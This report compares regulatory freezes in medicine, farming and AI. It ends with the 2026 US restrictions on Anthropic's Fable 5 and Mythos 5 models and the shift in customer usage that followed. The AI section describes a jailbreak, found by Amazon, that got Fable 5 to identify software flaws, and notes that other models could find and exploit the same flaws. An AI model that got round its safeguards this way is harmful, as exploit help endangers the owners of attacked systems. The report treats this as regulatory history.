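The review did not cover drugs from before 1938. In the 1980s, a congressman held a hearing on E-Ferol, a vitamin E injection sold without FDA approval that doctors linked to the deaths of several premature babies. The congressman then asked the FDA for a list of every drug on sale without an approved application. According to Citeline's *FDA's LIST OF DRUGS MARKETED WITHOUT APPROVED NDAs*, the list contained 5,150 drugs, and the largest group, of 2,400, consisted mostly of pre-1938 medicines such as codeine, digitalis and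 phenobarbital.

Strictly speaking, most of these drugs had no legal right to stay on the market. The FDA's *Unapproved Drugs* explains that the law exempts some grandfathered drugs, but the agency knows of no prescription drug that qualifies. They stayed on sale because the FDA lacked the staff to examine them all, and because doctors relied on some of them.

More than 15 million Americans were taking levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, when the FDA decided that it needed approval. Doctors knew that it worked, but its quality varied from batch to batch. A sudden ban would have done more harm than the inconsistent pills. The agency gave manufacturers four years to improve their products and apply for approval, and eight of them had approved versions by 2003, according to the FDA's *Questions and Answers on the Unapproved Drug Compliance Policy Guide (CPG)*.

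The same approach might suit an AI model that hospitals can't do without. A regulator could let it stay in use for a fixed time while the developer repaired it, as long as the regulator was prepared to enforce the deadline.

### Gene therapy after Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger was an 18-year-old who controlled a rare liver disease with a strict diet and drugs. In September 1999, he volunteered for a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Researchers altered an adenovirus, a type of virus that can cause colds, to carry a working copy of the gene he lacked, and injected him with it. His immune system reacted violently, and he died four days later.

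FDA investigators found that the researchers had broken the existing rules. Earlier volunteers had suffered liver damage that should have led the team to pause the trial, and Gelsinger's blood ammonia had been too high for him to take part. In January 2000, the agency suspended all of the institute's human trials. Other groups faced closer scrutiny, their investors grew more nervous, and many people lost faith in the field. The FDA did not approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until December 2017.

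Researchers used some of those 18 years to find better ways to deliver genes, because in 1999 they had no safe and reliable one. The backlash therefore doesn't account for the whole delay. James Wilson, who had led the institute, turned to adeno-associated viruses, which usually provoke a weaker immune reaction. In the early 2000s, his laboratory discovered new types that were used in later treatments. Scientists had already begun testing this family of viruses in people before Gelsinger died, so the slowdown may have focused attention on a safer method rather than produced it. Even these viruses can be dangerous at high doses. Two teenage boys died of liver failure in 2025 after treatment for muscular dystrophy.

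Another group of trials suggests the opposite. In 2000, doctors in Paris reported using gene therapy to treat babies born almost without an immune system. Two years later, some of the children developed leukaemia, because the virus used to deliver the treatment had inserted its genes next to a gene that can cause cancer. At least five of the 20 children treated in Paris and London developed leukaemia in this way. Researchers then redesigned the virus, and in a 2014 report on nine boys who had received the new version, none had developed leukaemia after one to three years.

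If governments had stopped every gene therapy trial in 1999, researchers would not have discovered this danger so soon, but those children would not have developed leukaemia from the treatment. Many would have needed bone marrow transplants from poorly matched donors instead, and some would have died from the transplants.

Gene therapy gives mixed evidence on whether a pause helps. Laboratory work on better viruses for delivering genes could continue while human trials stopped, but some dangers appeared only in patients, years after treatment. No older gene therapy was on sale, so the slowdown could not keep one in use. Patients were still treated with diets, drugs and transplants, and whether these were worse for them than gene therapy depended on the disease.

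### Devices that get clearance by resembling older ones

Most medical devices reach the American market by a route called 510(k). The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate, but usually doesn't need to run a clinical trial. The new device can then serve as the predicate for another, so a chain of approvals can stretch back decades.

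The 510(k) route requires less screening of new devices that resemble old ones. A company with a very different design may have to use a slower route, even if the design is safer. The rule therefore encourages companies to keep copying old devices more than it keeps the old devices themselves in use.

If a predicate has a dangerous flaw, devices authorized by comparison with it might have the same flaw. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examined devices that had been through a Class I recall, the FDA's most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 with identifiable predicates, 56 (44%) had relied on a predicate with its own Class I recall. The researchers also followed devices forward in time and found that those with such a predicate were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall as those in a matched comparison group (95% confidence interval 3.6 to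 11.4).

The type of device may explain part of this difference. A ventilator is more likely to have a serious recall than a bandage, and its predicate will usually be another ventilator. Matching reduces this problem but may not remove it. A critic quoted by RAPS (2023), a society for regulatory specialists, said that a recall can also result from an unforeseen event or a later change to the product, so the original design may not be the cause.

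A larger study found a weaker link. Everhart, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, used software to extract the predicates of 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. Manufacturers had recalled 4,007 of the devices, or 11.4%, by the end of 2020. Devices with three or more predicates under ongoing recall, fewer than 1% of the total, were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled themselves. According to a University of Minnesota summary of the research, manufacturers don't have to tell the FDA that a predicate is under recall. Requiring them to do so would be a simple improvement.

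Everhart and colleagues also found that devices with older predicates had slightly fewer recalls. When the newest predicate was one standard deviation older, the chance of recall was 0.8 percentage points lower. This may be because the older predicates are the good designs that survived, or because companies use them for simple products. The danger seems to come from relying on faulty designs, and the study gives no evidence that relying on old ones is dangerous in itself.

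Stricter testing before sale doesn't find every fault either. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) describes a study of 193 high-risk devices that passed the FDA's most demanding review between 2014 and 2023. By July 2025, 68 of them (35%) had undergone a serious recall, half of them more than 2.6 years after approval. The main clinical studies had typically followed patients for only six to nine months. A regulator that tests an AI model for a few weeks before release should likewise expect to miss problems that appear later.

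### Why medical AI mostly stands still

The FDA has authorised about 1,450 devices that use AI, mostly through the 510(k) route, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most do one narrow job, such as finding signs of a stroke on a scan. They generally run a fixed algorithm, so they don't learn from new patient data after authorisation.

Fixed algorithms suited the FDA because it examines a device once and expects it to stay largely the same. If a program kept changing, the FDA's test results would soon apply to a version no longer in use. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that experts can examine how most of the fixed programs reach their decisions.

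But a manufacturer that wants to improve a fixed program may need to file a new submission. That raises the cost of a retrofit, as New Source Review did for owners of old power plants. A hospital could keep using a less accurate version while the manufacturer gathered evidence and waited for an answer.

The FDA proposed a way round this in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without seeking approval again. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), two lawyers who summarised the agency's guidance, stress that the company must follow the plan exactly.

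*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, was updated under its plan. The developers retrained the program and tested it on patients whose data they had not used in training. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and ruling it out, and do no worse than the old version in particular groups of patients. This is the kind of comparison Huber wanted regulators to make.

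Few AI devices have been authorised with a predetermined change control plan. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, examined 794 AI devices that the FDA had authorised between 2023 and 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher figure for 2024 alone, with plans for 28 of 168 devices (16.7%). The two studies evidently selected or counted devices differently.

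Dabek and colleagues could not identify what held companies back. Some may have no updates in mind or find it hard to describe a future improvement precisely enough. Companies can also update products through the ordinary route when they need to, so the low numbers don't prove that medical AI is out of date. But they suggest that legal permission to update a product isn't enough to make companies plan updates.

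### From medical devices to general-purpose models

A lung program does one task, and its developers can measure how often it is right. A general-purpose model might summarise a patient's notes, write software and answer legal questions, and its developer can't list every way in which the next version will differ. A plan like Fibresolve's could therefore cover a safety filter or a correction to known errors, but probably not a new generation of the model.

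The FDA is still working out how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images and includes the models behind chatbots. In August 2026, the agency asked for comments on the question (FDA, 2026). The next month, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. According to the law firm Katten, the FDA's ideas include a "competency assessment" modelled loosely on the training of doctors, and monitoring of the general-purpose model a device is built on. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA has not said what evidence a company needs if it uses one AI model to choose improvements to another.

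That dependence on someone else's model could create lock-in even without an accident or ban. A device maker that had tested its product with one version of a hosted model would want that version to stay available, because switching might mean repeating the tests. If many hospitals used the device, the model's developer would face pressure to keep the old version running after it had better ones.

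Medicines are a poor guide to the larger dangers of AI. A bad drug harms the people who take it, but an AI model could harm people who have never used it, for instance by helping someone break into a computer network. The history of medical regulation is more useful for understanding ordinary errors and how regulators behave. It suggests that people find ways around a slow approval process. American companies took their new drugs to Britain. In 2026, patients waiting for the first generative AI device reviewed by the FDA could already describe their symptoms to a general-purpose chatbot that the agency had never reviewed.

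## Genetically modified crops and pesticides: what long approval freezes left in use

In 1998, the European Union (EU) stopped approving new genetically modified (GM) crops, which have genes added or altered in a laboratory, although no such crop had caused an accident. The halt lasted until 2004, and European farmers still grow very few GM crops, so the case shows how long a backlash can last. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the older alternative, conventional farming, may have been just as safe. The EU's later restrictions on insecticides better show what people use when they lose a newer product.

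### A halt without an accident

European governments mostly liked GM crops in the early 1990s because they expected them to make farming more competitive. *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States*, a paper for a Council on Foreign Relations workshop, describes how this changed. Under a 1990 law, a company needed permission to sell a GM crop, and any member country could object. One of the first applications, for a British oilseed rape, took three years. In 1996, the British government announced that ten people had developed a fatal brain disease, probably because of BSE, or mad cow disease. The government had insisted for years that BSE was no danger to people, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, had accepted that claim.

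The first American GM soybeans arrived in Europe later that year, mixed with ordinary ones and unlabelled. Between 1996 and 1998, the share of British people who strongly opposed GM food rose from 29% to 40%. Monsanto, the American company that sold much of the seed, ran advertisements to win people over. The share of British consumers with a negative opinion of GM products rose from 44% before the campaign to 51% after it.

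The Pew Charitable Trusts point out that the food scares had nothing to do with GM food, but the scares had taught people to distrust official reassurance. According to an article in Times Higher Education, politicians wrongly denied the danger from blood contaminated with the AIDS virus in the 1980s, then from BSE, then from dioxin in food in 1999. The dioxin scandal came after approvals had stopped, so it can only have prolonged the halt. An AI backlash might similarly draw on anger about something else, such as a failure to protect people from an older technology.

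The EU halted approvals of GM crops without passing a law to do so. In June 1999, ministers from Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would suspend new authorisations until the EU adopted rules for labelling and tracing GM products. The United States challenged the halt at the World Trade Organization (WTO), and the EU denied that a moratorium existed. The WTO panel found that one had been in force from June 1999 to August 2003 and had caused "undue delays", according to the US trade office's page *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*. A freeze on AI models could also happen informally, if officials stopped deciding applications.

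The halt ended on 19 May 2004, when the Commission approved an insect-resistant sweetcorn called Bt-11. Scott reported in *Euro GM moratorium ends* that the Commission made the decision because the member countries had failed to reach one. The approval covered food use only, so farmers still couldn't plant Bt-11.

The backlash also affected older GM crops. From 1997, some countries banned crops that the EU had already approved, and Enviweb's *Chronology of EU Moves on Gene Crops and Foods* reports that environment ministers later voted to uphold eight such bans. The EU's first labelling rule for new foods, in May 1997, exempted the GM soybeans and maize already on the market, but a second rule covered them four months later. The restrictions favoured conventional crops over GM crops much more than they favoured old GM crops over new ones.

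### One maize from the 1990s

The main GM crop left in European fields was MON810, a maize that makes its own insecticide. A gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) lets it produce a protein that kills corn borers, caterpillars that tunnel through the stems. Spanish farmers have grown some type of Bt maize since 1998. Guerrero (2025), in *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual*, a US Department of Agriculture report on Spain, says MON810 is the only GM crop approved for cultivation in the EU, and that Spain has about 95% of the EU area planted with it.

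Besides MON810, farmers in the EU planted Amflora, a GM potato, on very small areas in 2010 and 2011. *GMO cultivation drops in EU*, from GMWatch, a group that campaigns against GM crops, reports 103 hectares in Sweden in 2010 and 25 in 2011.

MON810 remained approved, but EU farmers planted much less of it. The Czech Republic and Slovakia stopped growing it in 2017, when the EU total was 130,571 hectares, according to GMWatch's *In 2017 the GM crops planting area in the EU declined*. Inf’OGM's *Europe* reports that the total was down to 69,910 hectares by 2022, and that MON810's share of Spanish maize had fallen from 32% in 2014 to 16%. Worldwide, farmers grew GM crops on a record 216 million hectares in 2025, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data* (2026).

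The freeze kept newer GM crops out of European fields without increasing the use of the old one, MON810. Most farmers went on growing conventional maize, and MON810 was legal in too few places to benefit from the lack of competition. All or parts of nineteen EU countries banned it, according to the US Department of Agriculture, as quoted in *USDA* (2021) on the Genetic Literacy Project, a site that supports biotechnology.

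European farm animals eat large amounts of imported GM feed. In December 2025, the Commission authorised or renewed four more GM crops for import as food and feed, but not for planting. The member countries were again deadlocked, according to the European Commission's *Commission authorises and renews use of four safe genetically modified crops* (2025). Europeans therefore use the products of a technology that their own farmers mostly can't use. People in a country that froze its own AI models might similarly use foreign ones, unless the country also blocked access to them.

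### Was conventional farming the less safe choice?

Huber's premise that new products replace old ones holds fairly well for GM crops, since a field of GM maize replaces a field of ordinary maize. His belief that the new product is safer is much harder to confirm.

A survey of European farmers provides some evidence that growing genetically modified Bt maize can reduce insecticide spraying. In *The impact of restrictions on neonicotinoid and fipronil insecticides on pest management*, Kathage, Castañera and colleagues (2017) asked maize growers about the insecticides they sprayed on plants or put in the soil. In 2012, 97% of those in Aragon, Spain, used none, compared with 51% in Aquitaine, France. Nearly all the Aragon farmers, and most of those in Aquitaine, sowed seed coated with insecticide. They suggest that Aragon's high use of Bt maize may explain the low spraying there. But the two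 regions have different climates and pests, so Bt maize may account for only part of the gap.

There was also evidence of possible harm. In 1999, Cornell University researchers reported that Bt maize could kill monarch butterfly caterpillars in laboratory tests. The following year, a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences endorsed the safety of the GM foods then on sale, but recommended long-term studies of future ones. It also called for closer oversight of virus-resistant crops, because some ecologists feared they would breed with wild plants and create hard-to-control weeds.

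The US trade office argued in Times Higher Education's *Biotech Crops* (2006) that the halt was political and not based on any health or safety risk. As the complainant in the WTO case, it had an interest in saying so. Even if it was right, that would only mean GM crops were about as safe as conventional ones. In that case, a freeze can last for decades and cost farmers a great deal without causing any accidents.

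The older product has a clearer disadvantage in the case of Golden Rice, a GM rice that contains beta-carotene. The body turns beta-carotene into vitamin A, and a shortage of that vitamin blinds and kills young children in poor countries. Scientists announced the first version in 2000, but the Philippines did not let farmers grow Golden Rice commercially until 2021, and an appeals court there revoked the permit in 2024. Regulation and protest explain only part of this delay. The first version made too little beta-carotene, and a later one yielded less than local varieties in field trials. Any estimate of the deaths caused by the delay depends on how soon a good version would have been ready and how many families would have eaten it.

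### Gene editing and the exemption for older methods

Since the mid-twentieth century, plant breeders have exposed seeds to radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations, then kept the useful plants. The EU's 2001 law on GM organisms exempted this method. Gene-editing tools such as CRISPR, which scientists described in 2012, change a chosen place in a plant's DNA. They can produce the same kinds of small mutation with far fewer unplanned ones.

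In July 2018, the European Court of Justice ruled that the exemption from the EU's GM crop rules covered only methods with a long safety record. Gene-edited plants therefore needed the same risk assessment, authorisation and labelling as other GM crops, while breeders could still irradiate seeds and sell the resulting varieties without any of these. The ruling grandfathered methods, so it protected new varieties made with older methods as well as existing ones. It also made it hard for developers of new methods to qualify for the exemption, because a method can't build up a long safety record in Europe if the rules keep it out of European fields.

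The ruling clearly meets the first test, since the rules were stricter for the newer method. Whether it meets the second is again doubtful. Gene editing is more precise than irradiation, but breeders discard most damaged plants before selling anything, and irradiated varieties have been grown for decades with no known disaster.

*Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) describes a new EU regulation, which the Parliament and member countries adopted in June 2026. The regulation covers plants made with "new genomic techniques", which include gene editing, and sorts them into two categories. Category 1 plants have a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced, and the EU will treat them as ordinary plants once officials have verified this. Plants with more complex changes go into category 2 and stay under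 the GM rules.

According to a patent attorney's summary (Shaw, 2026), the regulation came into force on 16 July 2026, but most of it will not apply until 17 July 2028. By then, gene-edited crops will have spent ten years under the rules that the court applied to them. The Commission still has to write the detailed procedures.

Plants that tolerate herbicides or make their own insecticide can't enter category 1, however small the genetic change. Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* reports that the Parliament asked for this exclusion. According to Global Affairs Canada (2026), Canada objected that the reasons for the exclusion seemed to concern growing the plants, but the Commission confirmed that it would cover imports too. Plants that make their own insecticide are the most likely to replace spraying, so the exclusion may keep some older pesticides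 in use.

The change did not help older GM crops. In October 2026, GMWatch's *Review 606* noted that the industry had not managed to roll back the restrictions on them. Legislators found it easier to exempt something that seemed different from the crops people feared than to allow those crops again. If an AI freeze ended the same way, regulators might approve a new kind of system long before a safer version of the kind that had caused the alarm.

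### What farmers used instead of neonicotinoids

Neonicotinoids are insecticides that farmers usually apply as a seed coating. The growing plant absorbs the chemical, which protects it from insects but also reaches its pollen and nectar. In 2013, after a review of the risk to bees, the EU banned most uses of three neonicotinoids on maize, oilseed rape and sunflowers. It also restricted fipronil, another seed coating, but many older insecticides stayed legal.

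Unlike the halt on GM crops, this restriction applied to products already in use. But it removed fairly new products and left farmers to choose among older ones, so it is a closer test of substitution. Kathage and colleagues, who included researchers at the European Commission, surveyed 800 farmers in eight regions who had used the restricted chemicals, asking about two growing seasons before the restriction and one after it. The table counts every time a farmer sprayed an insecticide or put one in the soil, including repeat uses of the same chemical, but leaves out seed coatings.

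| Crop and region | Treatments per hectare, 2012 | Treatments per hectare, 2014 | Main substitute for the restricted coating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oilseed rape, East of England | 0.74 | 3.42 | Pyrethroid sprays |
| Oilseed rape, eastern Germany | 2.32 | 3.11 | Pyrethroid sprays |
| Oilseed rape, Czech Republic | 3.60 | 4.36 | Several kinds of spray |
| Sunflower, northern Hungary | 0.23 | 0.85 | Several kinds of spray |
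| Maize, Aquitaine | 0.61 | 0.88 | Thiacloprid coating, pyrethroids in the soil |
| Maize, Aragon | 0.03 | 0.24 | Thiacloprid coating |
| Sunflower, Andalusia | 0.15 | 0.11 | Tefluthrin coating |
| Maize, Lombardy | 1.18 | 1.10 | Little change, as Italy had banned the coatings in 2008 |

Farmers changed their practices least where they could buy seed with another coating. In Aquitaine, the share using thiacloprid, a neonicotinoid that the EU had not restricted, rose from 5% to 90% in a year. Where no other coating was available, farmers mostly sowed uncoated seed and sprayed more. The East of England had the largest increase in spraying, though the table exaggerates the change because it doesn't count the lost coating as a treatment. If each coating counts as one treatment, the total number of treatments roughly doubled, from about 1.7 to 3.4.

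The restriction probably caused most of the English increase, since spraying there had been steady before the ban. It is less clearly the cause of the increases in Aragon and the Czech Republic, which had begun a year earlier. In Hungary, the share of farmers using neonicotinoid-coated seed fell before the ban, from 92% in 2012 to 14% in 2013, apparently because seed companies expected the restrictions and did not want to be left with unsellable stock. An AI developer that expected a ban might likewise shelve a model before any law passed.

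### Were the substitutes older and more harmful?

Most of the sprays were older than neonicotinoids, which arrived in the 1990s. Pyrethroids became common in farming in the 1970s, and chlorpyrifos, which some of the farmers also used, dates from the 1960s. However, farmers in Aquitaine and Aragon did not move to an older generation of insecticide when they changed their seed, because thiacloprid is itself a neonicotinoid, about as old as the ones it replaced.

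Lundin (2021), in *Consequences of the neonicotinoid seed treatment ban on oilseed rape production*, describes what happened in Sweden over a longer period. Neonicotinoid seed coatings had replaced coatings from two older groups of chemicals, carbamates and organophosphates, around 2000. After the ban, farmers did not go back to the older coatings. Many changed crops instead. The area of spring-sown oilseed rape fell by about 90%, while the area of the autumn-sown kind, which yields more, grew by about 40%, helped by milder winters and hardier varieties. Yields per hectare held up, but spraying with pyrethroids probably increased.

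Lundin calls the environmental effects of the move to sprays "unclear". Sprays and coatings may do similar harm to the insects that eat pests. He suggests that bees may be better off, because an early spray reaches them less than a chemical in the pollen and nectar does. Swedish field studies had found that the coatings harmed wild bees, and SLU, the Swedish agricultural university, says this research supported the ban. The Irish Farmers Journal's *What the neonicotinoid ban means for farmers* gives a more pessimistic account of Britain, where many growers repeatedly sprayed pyrethroids, which kill a wide range of insects.

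In January 2020, the EU withdrew its approval of two of the substitutes, chlorpyrifos because of possible damage to children's developing brains and thiacloprid partly because it might harm human reproduction. So farmers had partly replaced a danger to bees with chemicals that regulators came to consider dangerous to people. Kathage and colleagues measured how much insecticide farmers used but not how many bees or people it harmed, so their survey can't show whether the switch made things worse overall.

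The old sprays also became less effective. Heavier use of one type of insecticide favours the insects that survive it. In the autumn of 2014, a pyrethroid was the only chemical English growers could use against the cabbage stem flea beetle while their seedlings were emerging, and some beetles were already resistant to it. *Assessing the impact of the restrictions*, from the British farming body AHDB, estimates that the beetle destroyed about 5% of the planted oilseed rape and that farmers successfully replanted less than a third of what was lost.

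The restrictions outlasted the alarm. In 2018, the EU extended the ban on the three neonicotinoids to all outdoor crops, although Farmers Weekly's *Total neonics ban sparks calls for urgent action on pests* quoted an AHDB director's warning that farmers would probably spray more. Some countries granted temporary exemptions. Romania, for example, let farmers use the coatings on maize and sunflowers from 2014 to 2016. These exemptions reduced the need for substitutes by allowing the chemicals that the EU considered a danger to bees.

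## What governments did after two AI alarms in 2026

In June 2026, the US government restricted two AI models after an alarm that, like the one over GM crops, had no known victims. The restriction lasted 18 days, compared with about six years for Europe's halt on GM crops. In July, OpenAI's models attacked a real company, and the government settled for promises. Nobody died in either case, so they don't show how governments would respond to a deadly accident, but they are evidence of which models officials restrict and what customers use instead.

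### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Fable 5 had heavy safeguards and was available to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations, for finding security holes in important software.

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to point out software flaws. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and then told the Treasury Secretary. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of Anthropic's competitors, but the government acted only against Anthropic.

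The next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. When it did neither, the Commerce Department barred it from giving foreign nationals either model without permission, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, and the order covered some of its own staff, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground", partly because it relied on export powers that don't suit publicly available AI systems.

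The government's main reason was national security. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that officials feared China could access or copy the model. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak. An official quoted in NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

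Politics may have mattered too. Earlier in the year, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company wouldn't let the military use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Some people in the industry saw the June order as further punishment (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). A White House official quoted in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) denied any connection and said the government's "number one priority is innovation".

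In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said the order did not apply to other models because none exceeded the level Mythos had set, so the government did not consider them threats to national security. The official said any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration first.

This threshold was based on ability rather than release date, but only the newest models had reached it, so in practice the government was stricter with new models than with old ones. If the government had kept the threshold fixed, the imbalance would have grown, because every later frontier model would have needed clearance while weaker models stayed on sale without it.

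### Was the withdrawn model safer than the ones that stayed?

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described Fable 5's safeguards as "substantially more effective than those of any previously deployed model". The company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to get past them. However, Anthropic strongly wanted access restored, and the statement gave no figures for the comparison.

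Anthropic later repeated Amazon's test on other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had found the same flaws. Fable 5 had also shown how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5.

Some outsiders agreed that the danger was not new. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, had received Amazon's report from Anthropic. She told Axios that Amazon's researchers had asked the kind of question that defenders normally ask. Danny Jenkins, the head of another security firm, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a weaker Claude model to take over a machine with ransomware, software that locks data until the owner pays.

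However, a better jailbreak might have given users access to far more dangerous abilities. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and almost any human expert. It expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would get past Fable 5's safeguards for a wide range of tasks. Older models could not do as much damage even without safeguards.

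Fable 5 was probably harder to misuse than the older models, but more useful to a criminal who succeeded. Anthropic's comparison is good evidence about Amazon's jailbreak, but it can't show how likely a worse one was.

Anthropic also warned that applying the government's standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". This is plausible, since many security experts think every current model can be jailbroken. But every old model would fail the same standard, so it would lock in older models only if officials applied it just to new models, or just to the most capable ones, as they did in June.

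### How the restrictions ended

Herrera and Nolan reported on the evening of 18 June that both models were still offline, though some accounts say they returned that day. The U.S. government first eased the restrictions on 26 June. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) describes a letter that let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies could then use Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

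The version with fewer safeguards came back first because the government could control who used it. Regulators who are unsure about a model's safeguards may prefer to choose its users. During a freeze, that would help large, well-connected organisations and leave small firms and the public on older models.

The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on rules for future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the right to bring back the restrictions (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

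Anthropic also added a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers for signs of danger. The company says the classifier stopped Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, some users complained that the returned model was worse at coding and refused basic biology questions.

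The new safeguard therefore moved some work back to an older model. This does little harm if the request was innocent, but if it was malicious, safety depends on Opus 4.8's safeguards, and that model could already find the flaws in Amazon's report.

### The request to hold back GPT-5.6

On 26 June, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models but offered them only to a small group of customers, at the government's request. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported that the government had to clear each customer. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described this more mildly, as telling the government who was taking part. OpenAI also objected to making such a process permanent, arguing that it kept the best tools from people who defend computer systems.

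Like Anthropic, OpenAI said its new model had the company's strongest safeguards so far, and had the same interest in saying so. Customers without access could still use GPT-5.5. After a short delay, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely in July.

No law required any of this. Earlier in June, Trump had signed an executive order that invited developers to show their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. The scheme was voluntary, but a company might not want to refuse after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. Someone familiar with the events told Axios that the government had created "a de-facto licensing regime".

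### What customers used instead

The most detailed figures come from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send work to hundreds of models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, added up the text that developers sent to each company's models. The table compares five companies' shares before Fable 5 launched, in the week of the launch and the order, and at the end of June.

| Company | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 23–29 June | Change since 9–15 June, in percentage points |
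|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.6% | −3.1 |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 22.1% | −2.4 |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.3% | −1.4 |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.5% | +1.6 |
| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 6.7% | +6.7 |

Anthropic's share fell by 3.1 percentage points after the week in which it launched and withdrew Fable 5. *Quantitative Analysis* concludes that most of that share went to GLM-5.2, the open Chinese model from Z.ai that Hugging Face later used to defend itself. If so, some developers who lost access to the newest American model switched to a foreign one that no government could shut off, rather than to an older Claude.

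The figures don't prove this. The fall is only 1.5 points if we measure from the week before the launch. GLM-5.2 also came out at almost the same time as the order. Z.ai gave it to subscribers on 13 June and published the weights on 16 June (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). It was nearly as good as the leading American models and much cheaper, so it would have gained users anyway.

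The zeros for Z.ai are also misleading, because the weekly shares seem to leave out the previous version, GLM-5.1. The blog's daily figures show that developers were already using it for almost 2% of OpenRouter's traffic.

Developers can abandon an old model quickly, as they did with GLM-5.1. They sent it about 50 billion tokens (pieces of text) on 15 June and 345 billion on 17 June, the day after the weights of its successor, GLM-5.2, came out. By 20 June they were sending it only 31 billion, because they had moved to the new model. The blog does not establish what caused the brief surge, which may have come from software that switches between models automatically.

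Large businesses move more slowly. In a Reuters report by Chen and Soni, one expert said that changing a company's AI system typically takes several months, and another expected "partial routing, not overnight replacement". Many firms had little to replace because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. Firms were mostly paying for versions of Claude Opus, according to spending records from the business payments company Ramp, cited in a report carried by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. The later versions of Opus stayed available throughout.

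Even after Fable 5 returned, businesses didn't use it much. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* found that it made up 6% of the tokens firms bought from Anthropic over the following month, and 11.4% of their spending. Hammond (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, reports that this was mainly because of its price, and also because older models could do most of the work. A separate breakdown of July spending on Anthropic's models, reproduced by Willison (2026), put Opus 4.8 at 28% and Fable 5 at 8%.

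Judging from these figures, the order probably caused little lock-in. If businesses would have used Fable 5 for 6% of their Anthropic work, the 18-day ban kept about 0.3% of a year's Anthropic work on other models. Demand might have been higher without the extra filters added when Fable 5 returned, but even three times the demand would keep the figure below 1%. Most customers were using older models by choice, and any extra harm from the order was probably too small to measure.

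The order may have had a larger effect on people's plans. According to Sobhan, some European politicians described America's power to cut off access as a "kill switch". Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, quotes analysts who expected companies and governments to look more closely at open models and at models from outside the United States. If they build on open models, their systems will be harder to repair or withdraw remotely after an accident.

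### The attack on Hugging Face and its political aftermath

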